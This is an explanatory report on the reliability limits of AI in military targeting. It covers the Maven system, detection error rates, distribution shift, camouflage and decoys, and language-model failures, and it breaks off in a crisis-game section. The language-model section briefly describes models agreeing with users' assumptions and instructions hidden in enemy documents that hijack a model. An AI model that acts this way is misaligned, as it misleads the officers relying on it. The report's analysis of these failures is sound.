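# Reliability limits of AI software in weapons and targeting, and what developers should disclose about them

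## What does AI do in weapons and targeting, and what counts as reliable?

In military targeting, armed forces choose what to attack, attack it and check the result. Machine-learning software, which learns patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules, is now used in most of that process. It marks vehicles in satellite pictures, merges radar tracks with intercepted messages on a single map, ranks the aircraft that could reach a target, drafts plans in ordinary English and, in some weapons, picks the target.

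The fullest public record is of an American system, the Maven Smart System, a platform for intelligence and targeting. It came out of Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense ("the Pentagon" for short, and named the Department of War since September 2025) set up in 2017 to bring such software to its forces. The Pentagon's drones were filming far more than its analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-integration company, stepped in. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute, describes in some detail how the platform works. Officials often call the platform Maven, though the name also covers the wider programme.

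Use of Maven grew quickly in 2026. It had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official said, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. That period included the war with Iran, in which Maven helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley. Vincent (2026) reports in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access* that a wider Marine Corps licence took effect on 1 October. The Coast Guard also wants the platform, according to Harper (2026) in *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*. Poland has signed a contract for it, Adamowski (2026) reports in *Poland picks Palantir's Maven to power military decision-making with AI*.

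### One target, from satellite image to damage report

Armed forces divide the targeting cycle in different ways. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), condenses several national doctrines into four phases: setting goals, identifying targets and the means to attack them, carrying out the mission, and assessing the effect. A finer division shows more clearly where software is used. Suppose an enemy missile launcher is at the edge of a wood.

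Computer-vision algorithms help find targets by scanning satellite images for particular classes of object, including missile launchers, towed artillery, radars and ships. The detections then appear in Maven in real time for the whole staff, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, which describes how one US Army corps works with them. In live video, a yellow box appears around the detected object.

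Next, an analyst has to identify the object by deciding whether the box really holds a launcher and, if so, whose it is. The analyst can call up signals intelligence, radar or documents about the same spot on the same screen. CSIS notes that human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels.

Nominating the launcher means putting it on a list of proposed targets. The staff must remove any targets they may not lawfully attack and rank the rest. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) says that commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations, missile batteries or senior commanders, and rank them by strategic importance.

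An officer with the authority to approve the strike then does so or refuses. At this step the software mostly carries the request up the chain of command, as *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes in its study of how the 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven for its artillery. The officer makes the decision, but may be judging the case on the same screen, and from the same data, used to put the launcher on the list.

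For a strike, Maven proposes aircraft or batteries and compares them by time to target, distance and fuel. The user picks one and sends the order. Other software can track moving targets. Blanchard and Bruun cite Israel's "Where's Daddy?", which reportedly uses mobile-phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person arrives at a given place.

Last, drones or satellites collect new images and the staff assess the damage. According to Klare, the system can review damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes, so a mistaken report can affect the next round of strikes.

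### Three kinds of software

People tend to call everything in that sequence "AI". *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) argues against this because a criticism that is sound for one military system often does not apply to another. Maven is a good example because it combines three quite different kinds of software.

Target recognition software takes an image or radar return and outputs a label, usually with a confidence score. It learns its labels from examples. Maven's system learned from at least four million labelled military objects, according to benvanroo's *Measuring the Machines that Kill*. (Benvanroo runs a defence-AI company and worked on Project Maven from 2018 to 2020.) The software becomes less reliable when a scene doesn't resemble its examples. Soldiers told Probasco about an algorithm that performed worse when the weather changed, which its developers then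 improved. A person can at least check for such errors by looking at the labelled part of the image to see whether it shows, for instance, a lorry.

A data-fusion platform joins records from different sources. The version of Maven at US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS's industry contacts say the number has risen a good deal since. The resulting map can be wrong even when every recognition algorithm works perfectly, because an entry is years old or the software has matched records that belong to two different buildings. A preliminary military assessment of the US strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, in February 2026 pointed to maps that still showed the site as part of a base. Fusion also concentrates the risk. In *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says Maven has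 replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems. Analysts once lost a great deal of time comparing printouts from separate terminals, but they had some chance of noticing that two of them disagreed.

Language models are general-purpose models that produce text. In Maven, people use them through Palantir's Artificial Intelligence Platform, where they can question documents, set up assistants and build small automated functions without writing code. From late 2024, the underlying model was Anthropic's Claude. A language model's typical error is harder to see than a misplaced box. benvanroo points out that users of an ordinary dashboard can see that a field is empty or that a date is from 2013, whereas a language model may turn the same record into a confidently worded paragraph that mentions neither the missing information nor the date. His firm sells software for managing such models, so he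 has an interest in the argument, but anyone with an outdated database could test it.

### Weapons that choose and software that advises

SIPRI's study mainly distinguishes between autonomous weapon systems and decision-support systems. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon system, it identifies, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some writers count landmines as an example. A decision-support system gives information to a person who decides. Autonomous weapons operate only during a mission, while decision-support systems can be used at almost any point in the targeting cycle.

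The difference between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems matters most when the software is wrong. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it attacks the bus unless something stops it. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, Blanchard and Bruun write, harm follows only if a person believes the output and acts on it. The most important safeguards for the weapon are therefore limits on target type, area and duration, while the safety of decision support depends heavily on whether users can challenge its output.

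The same system can be decision support or an autonomous weapon, depending on its settings. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to engage the selected target, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages it on its own. In an example closer to Maven, a Palantir representative told the defence publication Janes that a targeting message would go straight to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot would only need to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. By SIPRI's definition that is still decision support, since a person acts last. But the pilot is a check on the system only if they have enough time and some independent information to decide against firing.

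Blanchard and Bruun conclude that configuration, rules of engagement and command arrangements can determine which category a system belongs to. This complicates certifying a model as fit for military use. The firm that trained it may not know which setting it will run in, and an error rate that is tolerable when an attentive analyst checks the output before anyone acts on it may be intolerable without that check.

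### What "reliable" means

Blanchard and Bruun use the standard definition of reliability, which is the property that a system will function as intended for a given time in a given environment. A claim of reliability can be checked only if it gives specifics, so a usable definition is that a system is reliable if it performs a stated task, in stated conditions, at or below a stated error rate. "Reliable at spotting launchers" is too vague to check because it gives no conditions or error rate. A checkable claim would be "Finds nine in ten launchers in clear daylight satellite images of open country, and mislabels no more than one in twenty other vehicles." That claim does not cover other conditions, such as snow.

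Statements like that rely mostly on four measures, which an invented trial can illustrate. The test images contain 100 launchers and 900 lorries. The software labels 90 of the launchers as launchers, but it also mislabels 45 of the lorries as launchers.

- Recall is the share of real targets that the software finds. It found 90 of 100, so recall is 90%.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that it labels as targets. That is 45 of 900 lorries, or 5%.
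- Precision is the share of its target labels that are correct. It issued 135 labels and 90 were right, so precision is about 67%.
- Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the software is right. If 50 of the labels carry a confidence of 80%, about 40 of those should be launchers. If only 25 are, the software is overconfident, and an officer who acts on anything marked 80% is tossing a coin.

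None of these measures is enough on its own. Software that labels every object a launcher has a recall of 100%, and precision depends on how rare the targets are. Suppose the software from the developer's trial is used in a district with 10 launchers among 10,000 vehicles, and its recall and false-positive rate stay the same. It finds 9 of the launchers, but it also labels 5% of the other 9,990 vehicles as launchers, which makes about 500 false alarms. Precision drops from 67% to under 2%, even though the software hasn't changed. A buyer who knows only the precision from the trial therefore knows very little about what analysts will face.

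These measures suit target recognition, where each label is right or wrong. For a fusion platform, a more useful measure might be the share of records that are out of date or wrongly joined. Language models are even harder to assess, because a summary can leave out an important fact even when every sentence in it is accurate. The tests benvanroo proposes include checking whether a model flags entries known to be stale and measuring how often it misses protected sites compared with human reviewers under the same time pressure.

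Hardly any figures of this kind are public for Maven. Officials and analysts quote speed instead. According to benvanroo, a senior targeting officer could process 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it. Probasco reports that a cell of roughly 20 people matched the performance of an Iraq war cell of more than 2,000. CSIS holds that the platform can speed up decisions without losing analytical rigour, but it gives no error rate to support this. The essay by benvanroo does give accuracy figures, such as 65 to 75% for filtering a list down to lawful targets before language models arrived, but he calls them illustrative and does not specify the conditions or which kind of error they count. Even a small error rate would matter at the scale of the Iran campaign, where misidentifying one target in a hundred would mean 130 strikes on misidentified targets.

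### From developer to integrator to buyer

When error rates for military software exist, whoever holds them is often two or three contracts away from the person using the software. The developer trains a model, the integrator builds it into a military product, and the buyer is the government that pays for the product and uses it.

Maven has had a long supply chain. In the exercises that Probasco studied, a contractor named ECS Federal acted as integrator for at least 21 software and AI companies, and interviewees thought the number might be as high as 70. ECS added and dropped firms in 90-day cycles, and the programme sometimes gave several vision companies the same task to see whose algorithm did best. A separate company, MORSE Corporation, ran the testing. Palantir began as one of the suppliers and later shared the lead role. Within government, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency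 managed the computer-vision models, while the Chief Digital and AI Office paid for the platform's licences and managed its text functions, until a reorganisation that the Pentagon ordered in March 2026.

Knowledge of a system's limits can be lost at any handover between developer, integrator, buyer and analyst, even if no one hides it. The developer knows what the training data contained and where its own tests went badly, but may never see the classified material the model now processes. The integrator knows how the model's output reaches the screen. The buyer's testers examine a finished product, which may contain several firms' models. A warning such as "not tested on snow" reaches the analyst only if everyone along the way passes it on, and the yellow box the analyst sees on a map has no obvious place for it.

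The model inside a product can also change. After a contract dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon moved its Maven work from Claude to other companies' models. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, as saying that users liked OpenAI's ChatGPT "a lot better" and found Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, "way faster". Neither remark is about errors, and whatever users had learned about Claude's weaknesses may not apply to the models that replaced it.

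Information about a system's limits does not have to get lost between developers and operators. At the exercises, Probasco watched company engineers sit beside soldiers, teaching them the system and noting their complaints, and operators switched algorithms off when they saw accuracy dropping. But that was one corps with a small targeting cell, and a platform with more than 100,000 users can hardly provide an engineer for each of them.

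## Why do target-recognition systems fail outside their test conditions?

Target-recognition software learns from example images, so it makes more mistakes when the images it processes in use differ from those examples. Engineers call this difference distribution shift. It can come from snow, a new camera, a different flying height or an enemy that has started parking its vehicles under nets.

### How a detector learns from labelled images

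To build software that finds missile launchers, people first go through thousands of images, draw a box around every vehicle and record its type. A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), a review of Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The labelling is tedious and often goes wrong. Maven first relied on volunteers from the armed services, who were inconsistent and sometimes scrawled expletives on the images, Manson told The Wire China. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract for labelling alone.

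A computer then runs each image through a neural network, a long chain of calculations with millions of adjustable numbers. The network turns pixel brightness into a score for each type of vehicle. At first the scores are close to random. After each batch of images, a training program measures how far the scores are from the human labels and slightly changes each adjustable number in the direction that would have reduced the error. After many rounds, the scores mostly agree with the labels.

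The developer tests the trained system on images held back from training and picks a threshold, such as marking anything that scores above 0.6 as a launcher. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses, and a threshold that works in one set of conditions may be wrong for another. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes two studies that set thresholds on images resembling the training data and then used them in different conditions. Neither study could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions, and in one, the detector's errors there were mostly misses.

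Training strengthens any pattern that goes with the right label, whether or not the pattern is part of the vehicle. If every launcher in the training images stood on gravel and every lorry on grass, a network could label them correctly by recognising gravel. The held-back images would not expose the problem, because the launchers in them stand on gravel too.

*How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) measured how well a network could identify vehicles from the rest of the image in synthetic aperture radar (SAR). SAR builds a picture of the ground from radar echoes and works at night and through cloud. The standard test is MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles from the 1990s, on which modern networks score about 99%. More than half of the studies in the field still rely on it, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025), which introduced a larger set with 40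 types of civilian vehicle. Shaya blanked out the vehicles in both sets and trained a network on what remained. It still named the missing vehicle correctly 73% of the time on MSTAR, compared with 10% for guessing, and 63% of the time on the newer set, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

Such a shortcut works only while the background stays the same. Shaya also trained a network on whole images from two simple scenes, sandstone and bare soil. It scored 97% on held-back images from those scenes but 23% on images from a factory, a city and woodland. When Shaya hid everything except a square around the vehicle, the score on the new scenes rose to 31%. The background therefore caused some of the errors, but removing most of it recovered only a small part of the loss. A model pretrained on about 180,000 other radar images scored 17% on the new scenes.

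### A change of angle

The best-known military example became public in December 2021, when the news site Defense One published *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental target-recognition program. The program had learned from one sensor's angled views of a single surface-to-surface missile. Testers then had it look for several missiles in data from a different sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time", though it reported 90% confidence. He attributed the failure to the training data rather than the algorithm.

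Retellings have made the case sound firmer than it is. Air Force Times, for example, wrote in 2026 that the program scored 25% "in real conditions", although the first report describes a test. Simpson gave the figures as round numbers in a talk. The first report does not specify how many images the testers used, or whether 25% was the share of missiles found or the share of labels that were correct. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the case does not show how much the change in angle alone hurt performance.

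To isolate the effect of angle, Shaya trained networks on radar images taken at some angles and tested them at others, keeping the amount of training data constant. A network trained at a single angle scored between 83% and 89% on held-back images from that angle. Across all the networks, average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Covering more angles did not help, because each angle then had fewer images. It might help with far more data, but Shaya did not test that.

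Older results show higher accuracy. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020) surveyed methods trained on images taken at 17 degrees and found average accuracies of 98% at 30 degrees and 76% at 45. Those tests involved only three types of vehicle, though, and choosing among three is much easier than choosing among 40. In both sets of results, accuracy falls as the angle moves away from the one used in training.

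### Weather, camouflage and a changing enemy

Most public research on how weather affects object detection concerns driverless cars. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, trained five detectors on clear daytime street scenes and tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The largest drop, 63% of the clear-weather score, came at night. Detection of buses declined most and detection of cars least, perhaps partly because the training images contained almost 140,000 cars and fewer than 3,000 buses. An army with few pictures of a rare launcher has the same problem. Weather and darkness may not explain the whole drop, because the test images came from a separate collection with different roads and cameras.

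*Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (Stein, Eker and colleagues, 2026) reports a direct test of how camouflage affects the recognition of military vehicles. A team at the Dutch research organisation TNO trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 vehicle types, none of them camouflaged. Its average precision, a score out of 100 for finding each vehicle, naming its type and drawing a box accurately around it, was 87 on uncamouflaged vehicles and 57 on camouflaged ones. The photographs were taken close up from the ground, and even the camouflaged vehicles were easy to see. Branches and nets mainly hid the details that distinguish one type from another.

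The TNO researchers then used image-editing software to add artificial camouflage to some of the training photographs. The score on vehicles with real camouflage rose from 57 to 70, and performance on uncamouflaged vehicles held steady. Even pasting black bars over the vehicles raised the score to 63. But the method works only if someone can imitate the camouflage. The software drew leaves and nets well, but it drew multi-spectral camouflage, a specialised military covering, so badly that the added images lowered the score for that covering from 75 to 71. The score recovered after the researchers adapted the software with 14 pairs of example images, which an army may not have when a new kind of camouflage first appears.

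These systems can also fail when people's behaviour changes. *Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations* (The Strategist, 2024) points out that software may learn in peacetime to look for a habit that the enemy drops after a few weeks of fighting. Civilians may also fit the learned pattern, as when farmers dig a drainage ditch that looks like a trench. *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (Viveros Álvarez, 2024) gives the hypothetical case of a system that treats all ambulances as targets after fighters unlawfully use one. These are thought experiments, but the training method would allow such errors.

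### Maven's accuracy from Somalia to Ukraine

Maven showed the same effects in wartime. Its early algorithms, tested in Somalia in 2017, sometimes labelled clouds as flying school buses. Reports of their overall performance differ widely. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports about 80% accuracy a week into the first combat trials. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that more than half of the early detections were wrong. Both can be true if the first figure is something like recall (the share of real objects that were detected) and the second describes precision (the share of detections that were correct).

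The software improved in Afghanistan but got worse again elsewhere. *Point, click, destroy* reports that the models' success rate dropped from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines, where people walked in front of green jungle instead of dusty yellow ground. In Ukraine in 2022, the algorithms failed to recognise objects in snow. Manson told The Wire China that they also could not tell intact tanks from tanks that had lost their turrets, so staff could not use them to assess damage. Detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%.

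The target-recognition algorithms recovered after the US military collected satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and had its suppliers retrain the software. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine*, a podcast interview (Bateman and Manson, 2026), describes staff calling Microsoft and Amazon to demand better algorithms overnight. Distribution shift is therefore often fixable, but the fix requires images of the new conditions, people to label them, and time. An army may have none of these in the first days of a war.

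The most-quoted figures come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. According to Air Force Times, Maven correctly identified objects about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in adverse conditions such as bad weather. That low figure fits Manson's reporting on snow. The comparison with people is less reliable than it looks, because Manson also says that the Maven team struggled to judge its algorithms without a human baseline. The time analysts had to look at each image, for instance, would make a large difference. The data are also more than two years old, and the algorithms have changed since.

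### Where recognition stands in 2026

Newer detectors have not removed the problem. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested eight families of publicly available models on 80 videos from military sites in France and Norway. The team came from TNO, the arms manufacturers Kongsberg and Rheinmetall, and other European organisations. They kept the videos private, so none of the models could have learned from them. The software only had to mark people and vehicles, which is simpler than telling a launcher from a lorry.

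The best model scored about 30 out of 100. On small objects seen from the air, which drones often film, no model reached 10 on a stricter version of the measure. Some of the errors that lowered the scores were harmless, such as drawing a box around a tank but leaving out the gun barrel. These models were trained on civilian images, so a programme that trains on its own military images should do much better, and the researchers conclude that such training is still essential.

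They also found that improving a model for one view can make it worse at another. After extra training on civilian drone footage, one model's score rose from 17.5 to 27.1 on aerial images but fell from 26.9 to 18.9 on images from the ground. In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025) warn that this can happen in weapons too. If developers repeatedly adjust a system for trials in temperate Europe, it may do worse in the tropics, even if its original training data included tropical scenes.

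Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets "because they are all still camouflaged". He thinks it works in large offensives against targets in the open. His company builds semi-autonomous drones, so he has little reason to understate what they can do. However, his figure is an estimate based on practical experience, not a measurement from controlled trials.

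American work on recognising ships has met similar problems. The Maven team began collecting images of Chinese vessels on a large scale in 2023, and eventually showed the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff an algorithm that could recognise a Chinese destroyer. Accuracy is still "not where anyone would want it to be", Manson told The Wire China, and on a boat with a single camera, a drop of sea spray can interfere with tracking. In March 2026, she said that target recognition aboard drones had not yet succeeded, partly because it is hard to fit the algorithms to many kinds of drone.

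Some of the people Manson interviewed would accept those errors in a war at sea because, they argue, nearly everything remaining in the area is hostile once civilian ships have had time to leave. Their argument depends on how common targets are, and a short calculation shows when it works.

### Why a small rise in errors can swamp the real targets

In Section 1's example, precision fell sharply as targets became rarer, although the software had not changed. With distribution shift, the error rates themselves get worse. Suppose a district contains 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are launchers. In the developer's test, the software had a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%. If it did as well in the district, it would find 90 launchers and mislabel 198 of the other 9,900 vehicles as launchers. If snow lowered recall to 70% and raised the false-positive rate to 5%, it would find 70 launchers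 and mislabel 495 other vehicles.

| | Test rates | Field rates |
|---|---|---|
| Launchers found | 90 | 70 |
| Launchers missed | 10 | 30 |
| Other vehicles labelled as launchers | 198 | 495 |
| Labels for an analyst to check | 288 | 565 |
| Precision | 31% | 12% |
| Share of all 10,000 vehicles classified correctly | 98% | 95% |

The analyst has about twice as many labels to check, and seven out of eight are wrong. Accuracy, shown in the last row of the table, falls by only three points because most vehicles are lorries and the software still classifies most lorries correctly. A single accuracy figure can therefore mislead a buyer, since even software that never labelled anything as a launcher would score 99%.

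The general formula is

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

where p is the share of vehicles that are launchers, R is recall and F is the false-positive rate. It also shows which change does more harm. If only recall had fallen, precision would have been 26%. If only the false-positive rate had risen, it would have been 15%. When targets are rare, then, the false-positive rate is the figure that a buyer most needs to see measured in conditions like those of use.

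In the argument about a war at sea, p is much higher. If half the vessels in the area are hostile, precision is 93% even with the poor field rates. So the argument is sound as long as the civilians have left and friendly ships are elsewhere. In a city, or on a road full of refugees, p may be far below the 1% in the example.

By the same arithmetic, adding a second sensor could raise precision. Suppose it has the same test rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If the staff accept only the vehicles that both sensors label as launchers, 81 launchers and about four other vehicles remain, a precision of 95%. Independence is a strong assumption, however, since two algorithms trained on data from the same desert may both fail in snow.

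False alarms have been a serious problem for Maven. *Point, click, destroy* reports that long after its deployment in Ukraine, the system still produced ten incorrect detections per square kilometre assessed. At that rate, it would produce 1,000 in an area of ten kilometres by ten.

### Why the software can be confidently wrong

Recognition software often fails to give low confidence scores to the images it handles badly, which makes these errors harder for an analyst to cope with. One reason is the way many networks calculate confidence. For example, a network that covers only launchers, lorries and tanks produces three raw scores for each image, and a standard formula called softmax turns them into percentages that add up to 100. Raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 become about 94%, 5% and 2% (with rounding). The network has no "crane" or "none of these" option. If a picture of a crane produces those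 same scores, perhaps because the crane's long arm raises the launcher score, the output is "launcher, 94%". That percentage only compares the launcher with the two alternatives, so it does not measure how similar the picture is to anything in the training data.

Developers can adjust the percentages to match how often the software is right, a property Section 1 called calibration. But the usual methods need labelled images from the conditions where the software will be used. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of research on detectors in unfamiliar settings, concludes that detectors are often poorly calibrated in those settings. Their scores may become too high or too low, and the error can vary with the type or size of the object. Good calibration also doesn't make a detector accurate. In one study described in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, recalibration improved the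 confidence scores on foggy street scenes, but fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

Incomplete training data can make this worse, as Shaya found by imitating a reference library with gaps. In one experiment, 30 types of vehicle had training images at the angle used for the test, while ten had images only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network identified those ten correctly 9% of the time. The figure was 22% when none of the 40 types had images at the test angle, so adding those images for the other 30 types made the network worse at identifying these ten. It assigned 90% of their images to one of the 30 types it had seen at that angle. It identified those 30 types correctly 69% of the time, so a user who checked only them would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

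Shaya proposes a simple safeguard. The operator of a radar knows the angle of each image, and the developer knows which angles the library covers for each vehicle. The software could calculate the difference between the image's angle and the nearest one in the library, and send the image to an analyst when that difference is large. The network would not need to improve, but the developer would have to provide a list of what the training data covered. Angle is also an easy case because it is a single number that the sensor records. The same check would not work when the enemy changes its camouflage nets, because no instrument records that change.

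### Decoys and deliberate deception

Camouflage lowers recall by hiding real targets, and decoys lower precision by adding false ones. A decoy only needs to reproduce the features that the software relies on. If an enemy adds 100 decoys to the district in the example, and the software labels them as launchers as often as it does real ones, it will produce 90 more false labels. An analyst can dismiss many of the 198 mislabelled lorries at a glance, but the decoys were built to look like launchers to people too. If they fool the analyst as well, the final list will contain as many decoys as real launchers.

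An adversarial input is designed to make software give a wrong answer, though it may look ordinary to a person. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (2026) illustrates how researchers can design a vehicle's appearance to defeat detectors while it still blends naturally into the scene. Such deception can protect soldiers, but it can also endanger civilians. Viveros Álvarez warns that adversarial inputs could lead a system to classify civilian infrastructure as a military objective.

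Deliberate deception also makes any error rate measured in a test less reliable. A false-positive rate of 2% is an average over the images in the test set. Unlike snow, an enemy can look for the cases in which the software fails and produce more of them. The section on testing addresses how many trials would be enough to rule out such cases.

### When machines do better than people

Human analysts are not a reliable alternative either. Manson describes a case before Maven in which five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. Trajectory Magazine notes that sorting imagery by hand leads to burnout and errors from fatigue. Software doesn't get tired, and it can go through far more images. Kraus reports that during one live American raid, an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom all the human screeners had missed.

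In a second case, an analyst saw a shepherd walking into the picture just before a strike was due to launch. It had taken him 40 seconds to notice the man. When the Maven team later ran its software on the same video, it detected the shepherd in less than a second, according to *Point, click, destroy*. But the team already knew that there was a man in the video. The account doesn't include a count of false alarms, and in Afghanistan in 2018 the software was also labelling trees as people. Software that often mistakes other objects for people can still detect a real person quickly, so this result doesn't show that the software was reliable.

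The Modern War Institute's *MWI Autonomy Papers 2* (2026) makes a more careful claim, that algorithms can outdo people in scale but not necessarily in accuracy. Maven's developers similarly told Manson that software could search areas too large for any staff and pass on what it found for a person to check. The 2024 figures, if read as recall, show how this could work. Suppose 100 launchers are spread evenly over a region and analysts have time to examine a tenth of the images. With a recall of 84%, they find about eight. Software with a recall of 60% that examines every image finds 60. In snow, where its recall is 30%, it still finds 30, but the analysts have to pick them out from a great many false labels.

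The drop to 30% in the Philippines shows that a machine can be worse than a human, though one member of the Maven team told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human". This person had witnessed a friendly-fire attack in 2011 and said an algorithm would never have taken that shot. Another person in the programme blamed delays to Maven for the deaths of ten civilians in a US drone strike in Kabul in 2021. Nobody can test what the software would have done in either case.

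The case for using software is strongest where a false alarm does little harm. If it mistakes a tree for a person and warns that someone may have walked into the strike area, the crew loses a few seconds. But if it labels a tree as a fighter and puts it on a target list, the mistake is harmless only if somebody catches it.

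## How do language models fail in targeting and military planning?

A language model's mistakes are harder to spot than a misplaced box on an image (see Section 1). Developers advertise these models for summarising intelligence, drafting reports and answering questions in plain English, though Wood and colleagues note that journalists often repeat Palantir's marketing without scrutinising it further. Most of the language models' failures result from how they generate text.

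### How a model produces a sentence

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it calculates a score for every token that could come next. The softmax formula from Section 2 turns those scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If z is a token's raw score and T is the temperature, the probability of token i is

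P(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "The convoy is heading" and only two tokens are likely: "north", with a raw score of 2, and "south", with a raw score of 1. At a temperature of 1, the software writes "north" 73% of the time. At 0.5 the figure is 88%, and at 0.01 it is practically 100%. A low temperature makes the answer repeatable, but the convoy may still be heading south.

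Developers usually train a language model in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next token in a very large collection of text. People then rate its answers, and further training makes highly rated answers more likely, which is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. Recent models also train on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, but a computer can't check in the same way whether a building is still a barracks.

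### What goes wrong when a model reads a file

An analyst may ask a language model how many people sleep in a building when the file gives no figure. Answers to such questions in the model's training text nearly always contain a number, so the model assigns a high probability to a number even when it has no source for one. The resulting sentence, which engineers call a hallucination, may look just like one copied from a record.

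In *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems*, an assessment for an international commission on military AI initiated by the Dutch government, Boulanin (2025) considers what such errors could do in a weapon. In his hypothetical scenarios, a model misinterprets a spoken order and a weapon enters enemy territory that its commander had put off limits, or a model misjudges the likely harm to civilians and recommends the wrong course of action. He was writing in April 2025 about much weaker models. His criticism that developers lacked robust methods for estimating how likely a model was to give an untrustworthy answer has dated less. A falling error rate helps a commander only if someone can estimate that rate for the task at hand.

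Such figures are hard to obtain because people use one model for so many tasks. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) contrasts language models with a tool that uses an image to work out which areas a sniper could see. Testers know exactly what that tool should do. Early demonstrations of language-model products, however, offered something like an all-purpose "battle buddy" that could identify enemy units, analyse intelligence, suggest plans and send commands to a drone. Users will tend to try such a product on untested tasks. They may also ask questions that no amount of data can settle, such as where the enemy will move next, and the model can word its guess as smoothly as a fact.

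A common remedy for invented facts is retrieval. The system searches a store of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input, so that the answer can cite a source the analyst can open. This helps, but it creates another way to lose information. If the search misses the one page that mentions a clinic on a building's ground floor, the model never receives it. Even if the search finds the page, a summary of 300 pages has to leave out nearly everything and can easily omit a single line about a clinic.

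*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on 136 scenarios built from real conflicts since 1945. Removing between 20% and 80% of the tactical details made the models' decisions much worse. Human planners would presumably do worse too. An officer who is missing information needs a plan that lists the gaps, but the benchmark's main measures, which cover the quality, legality and speed of decisions, don't give credit for listing them.

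Models also tend to agree with the user. People often give higher ratings to answers that match their assumptions, so training on ratings can reward agreement. An officer who asks "Which of these buildings is the command post?" is assuming that one of them is. The most useful answer may be "none of them", but this phrasing makes the model less likely to say so.

Language models are also vulnerable to hidden instructions. A model receives its user's orders and the documents it reads as a single stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. An adversary can therefore hide instructions in a document, and a model that reads it may follow them. Developers train models to ignore such instructions, but the training does not always work. Intelligence work is especially exposed because the enemy wrote some of the documents. Boulanin adds that adversaries could tamper with training data, much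 of which comes from the open internet.

### The first crisis games

Much of the public evidence on language models and military decisions comes from simulated crises. In an early and influential experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of a model each run an imaginary country for 14 simulated days. The menu had 27 actions, from peace negotiations to a nuclear attack, and another model described the consequences after each day. The researchers scored every action:

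| Type of action | Score |
|---|---|
| De-escalation | −2 |
| Status quo | 0 |
| Posturing | 4 |
| Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Violent escalation | 28 |
| Nuclear escalation | 60 |

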